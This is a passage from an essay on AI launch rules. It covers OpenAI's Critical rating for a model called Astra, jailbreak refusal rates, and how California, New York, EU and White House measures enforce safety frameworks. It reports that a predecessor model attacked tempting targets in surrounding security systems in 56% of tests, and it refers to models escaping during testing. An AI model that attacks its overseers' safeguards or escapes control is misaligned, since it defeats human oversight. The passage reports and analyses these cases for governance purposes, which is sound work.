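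Working in this order can be defended, because a standard written in 2025 would have missed what OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack and might have required the wrong protections. But outsiders could not compare Astra with a standard written before anyone needed Astra to pass it.

The test results are encouraging but don't settle whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the estimate shows how much depends on OpenAI's other safeguards, including classifiers and account monitoring, to catch what the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI didn't state a minimum refusal rate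 for releasing Astra.

To test for misalignment, OpenAI gave both models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face attack and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This result, measured without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, is a large improvement on a known failure but weaker evidence about failures that haven't happened yet.

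OpenAI still deserves credit for declaring Astra Critical. Holden Karnofsky described strong pressure at Anthropic to find that models were below the highest thresholds, yet OpenAI made its declaration within a month of its first warning. By then, however, the finding no longer put the launch at risk, whereas Anthropic's leaders had expected a similar finding to mean a pause of years.

The threshold may also have less effect on later models, because OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards and to need few new ones for most releases. GPT-6.1 Terra, which it released in October, was also rated Critical. Reuse is sensible if the old protections still work, but it means the Critical rating will probably cause the longest delay the first time a model receives it.

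### What California enforces

Before California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, an outsider who thought OpenAI had broken its framework could only complain. According to Fortune (2026), the law requires large AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. The law addresses catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

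Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law lets a company write its own framework and change it, as long as the company publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described this to Nolan as a low floor, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, but must not violate it or lie about it.

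SB 53 therefore affects the four ways around a release rule differently. A company that waives its published 5% limit and launches at 6.2% may now be violating the law, but it can legally raise the limit to 7% before launching. Reclassification leads to an argument over wording, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Gaming the test is hard to prosecute unless the company also misleads people about the result.

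The 30-day period for publishing a change starts when the company makes it, so a company could amend its framework on Monday, launch on Thursday and publish the amendment several weeks later. A law that required publication 30 days before a change would make it much harder for companies to redefine their rules, because critics could object while the launch was still undecided. Legislators could exempt changes that made a rule stricter.

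### Two documents with different promises

OpenAI has since separated its legal duties from its own policy. It designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and as the summary of its safety policy for the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside it and covers, among other things, practices beyond what the law requires.

The legal document repeats the Critical cyber threshold almost word for word, as "Tier 3", but contains no rule to halt development. Instead, it commits OpenAI not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and OpenAI decides what is acceptable by holistic judgment. The document mainly covers released models, but also covers some internal use.

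The strictest promise in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be one that SB 53 doesn't enforce. If OpenAI ignored the halt while claiming to follow it, a prosecutor could still argue that the company had misled the public, but that would be harder to prove than a breach of the designated framework. Other developers have a reason to divide their promises the same way. Lawyers usually advise clients to put as little as possible in a document that a state can enforce.

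Because of the law, OpenAI's governance framework includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, a subject the company had dropped. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for manipulation, so there is no threshold that could stop a launch. It expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it.

### New York, Europe and the White House

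New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and resembles California's law. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. Its criterion was vague, but it could have blocked a launch, and no company could have rewritten it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories set their own risk tiers but commit not to release a model unless they find its risks acceptable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act and order them to withdraw a model from the EU market.

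In September 2026, OpenAI and five other companies signed an accord with the White House that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment and perhaps political retaliation, but no legal penalty.

| Measure | Can the company rewrite its criteria? | Who checks? | What can a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
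| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, with public notice | The attorney general and a new state office | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| EU code of practice | Yes, but it must send the new text to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model |
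| White House accord | Yes | An outside auditor | No legal penalty |

California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about eighteen hours' revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest its framework rule covers. New York's maximum for a repeated violation is a little over two days' revenue for the same company, and a European fine of 3% is about eleven days' revenue for a company of any size. Each launch could involve several violations, so the American totals might be higher. But neither American fine would persuade a large developer to give up an important launch, while a European order to withdraw a model might.

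Besides the fine, a finding that a company broke a safety law could help people suing it and alarm its customers, and executives would have to explain the launch under oath when defending the case. The damage could be many times greater than the fine, but it depends on somebody bringing a case.

### What an audit could add

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. California's attorney general has to learn of a possible breach before investigating it, and critics of GPT-5.3-Codex had to rely almost entirely on published documents. An auditor with access to the company could have checked how many employees were using the model, which protections were running and whether anyone had written a safeguards report. These are mostly factual questions, and answering them would have narrowed the dispute considerably.

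Auditors can do less about the framework itself. If their job is to compare a company's conduct with its own text, they have to accept even a weak text as the standard. They would also have had to interpret the same ambiguous sentence about autonomy, and a company that pays its auditor has some influence over that interpretation. The accountants' record suggests that this is a particular danger when the client is large, as every developer of the most advanced models is.

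Newman and colleagues, who want outsiders to help set the thresholds, point out that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the only judges of their products' safety. Similarly, American banks can't redefine the capital level at which regulators must act. None of the American AI measures takes launch thresholds out of the companies' control in this way. One practical obstacle is that the companies know most about what their models can do, so a government that wrote its own thresholds would need far more technical staff or would end up copying the companies'.

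### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation of GPT-5.3-Codex. No public ruling or penalty appears to have followed. The attorney general's pending lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the first major case in California, concerns models that escaped during testing, not a decision to launch one.

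OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the attack, it called for the law to go further. An expert quoted in Fortune thought the request might partly be meant to hinder competitors and to reassure regulators and investors. OpenAI may have had those motives and still be right. Voluntary rules are hard to keep because holding back a model has a commercial cost, which a stricter law would reduce by binding OpenAI's rivals too.

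The attorneys general of California and Delaware have another means of enforcement. They obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI when they allowed it to restructure as a public benefit corporation. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important concession requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits, when they make decisions about safety and security.

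That obligation directly addresses commercial pressure, and OpenAI can't remove it by amending a safety framework. But it governs the directors' reasons, which are hard to prove. A director who wants to launch before a rival does can sincerely argue that OpenAI's mission requires it to stay ahead, much as Anthropic's leaders argued when they gave up their pause commitment. To show otherwise, an attorney general would need evidence of what the directors were thinking.
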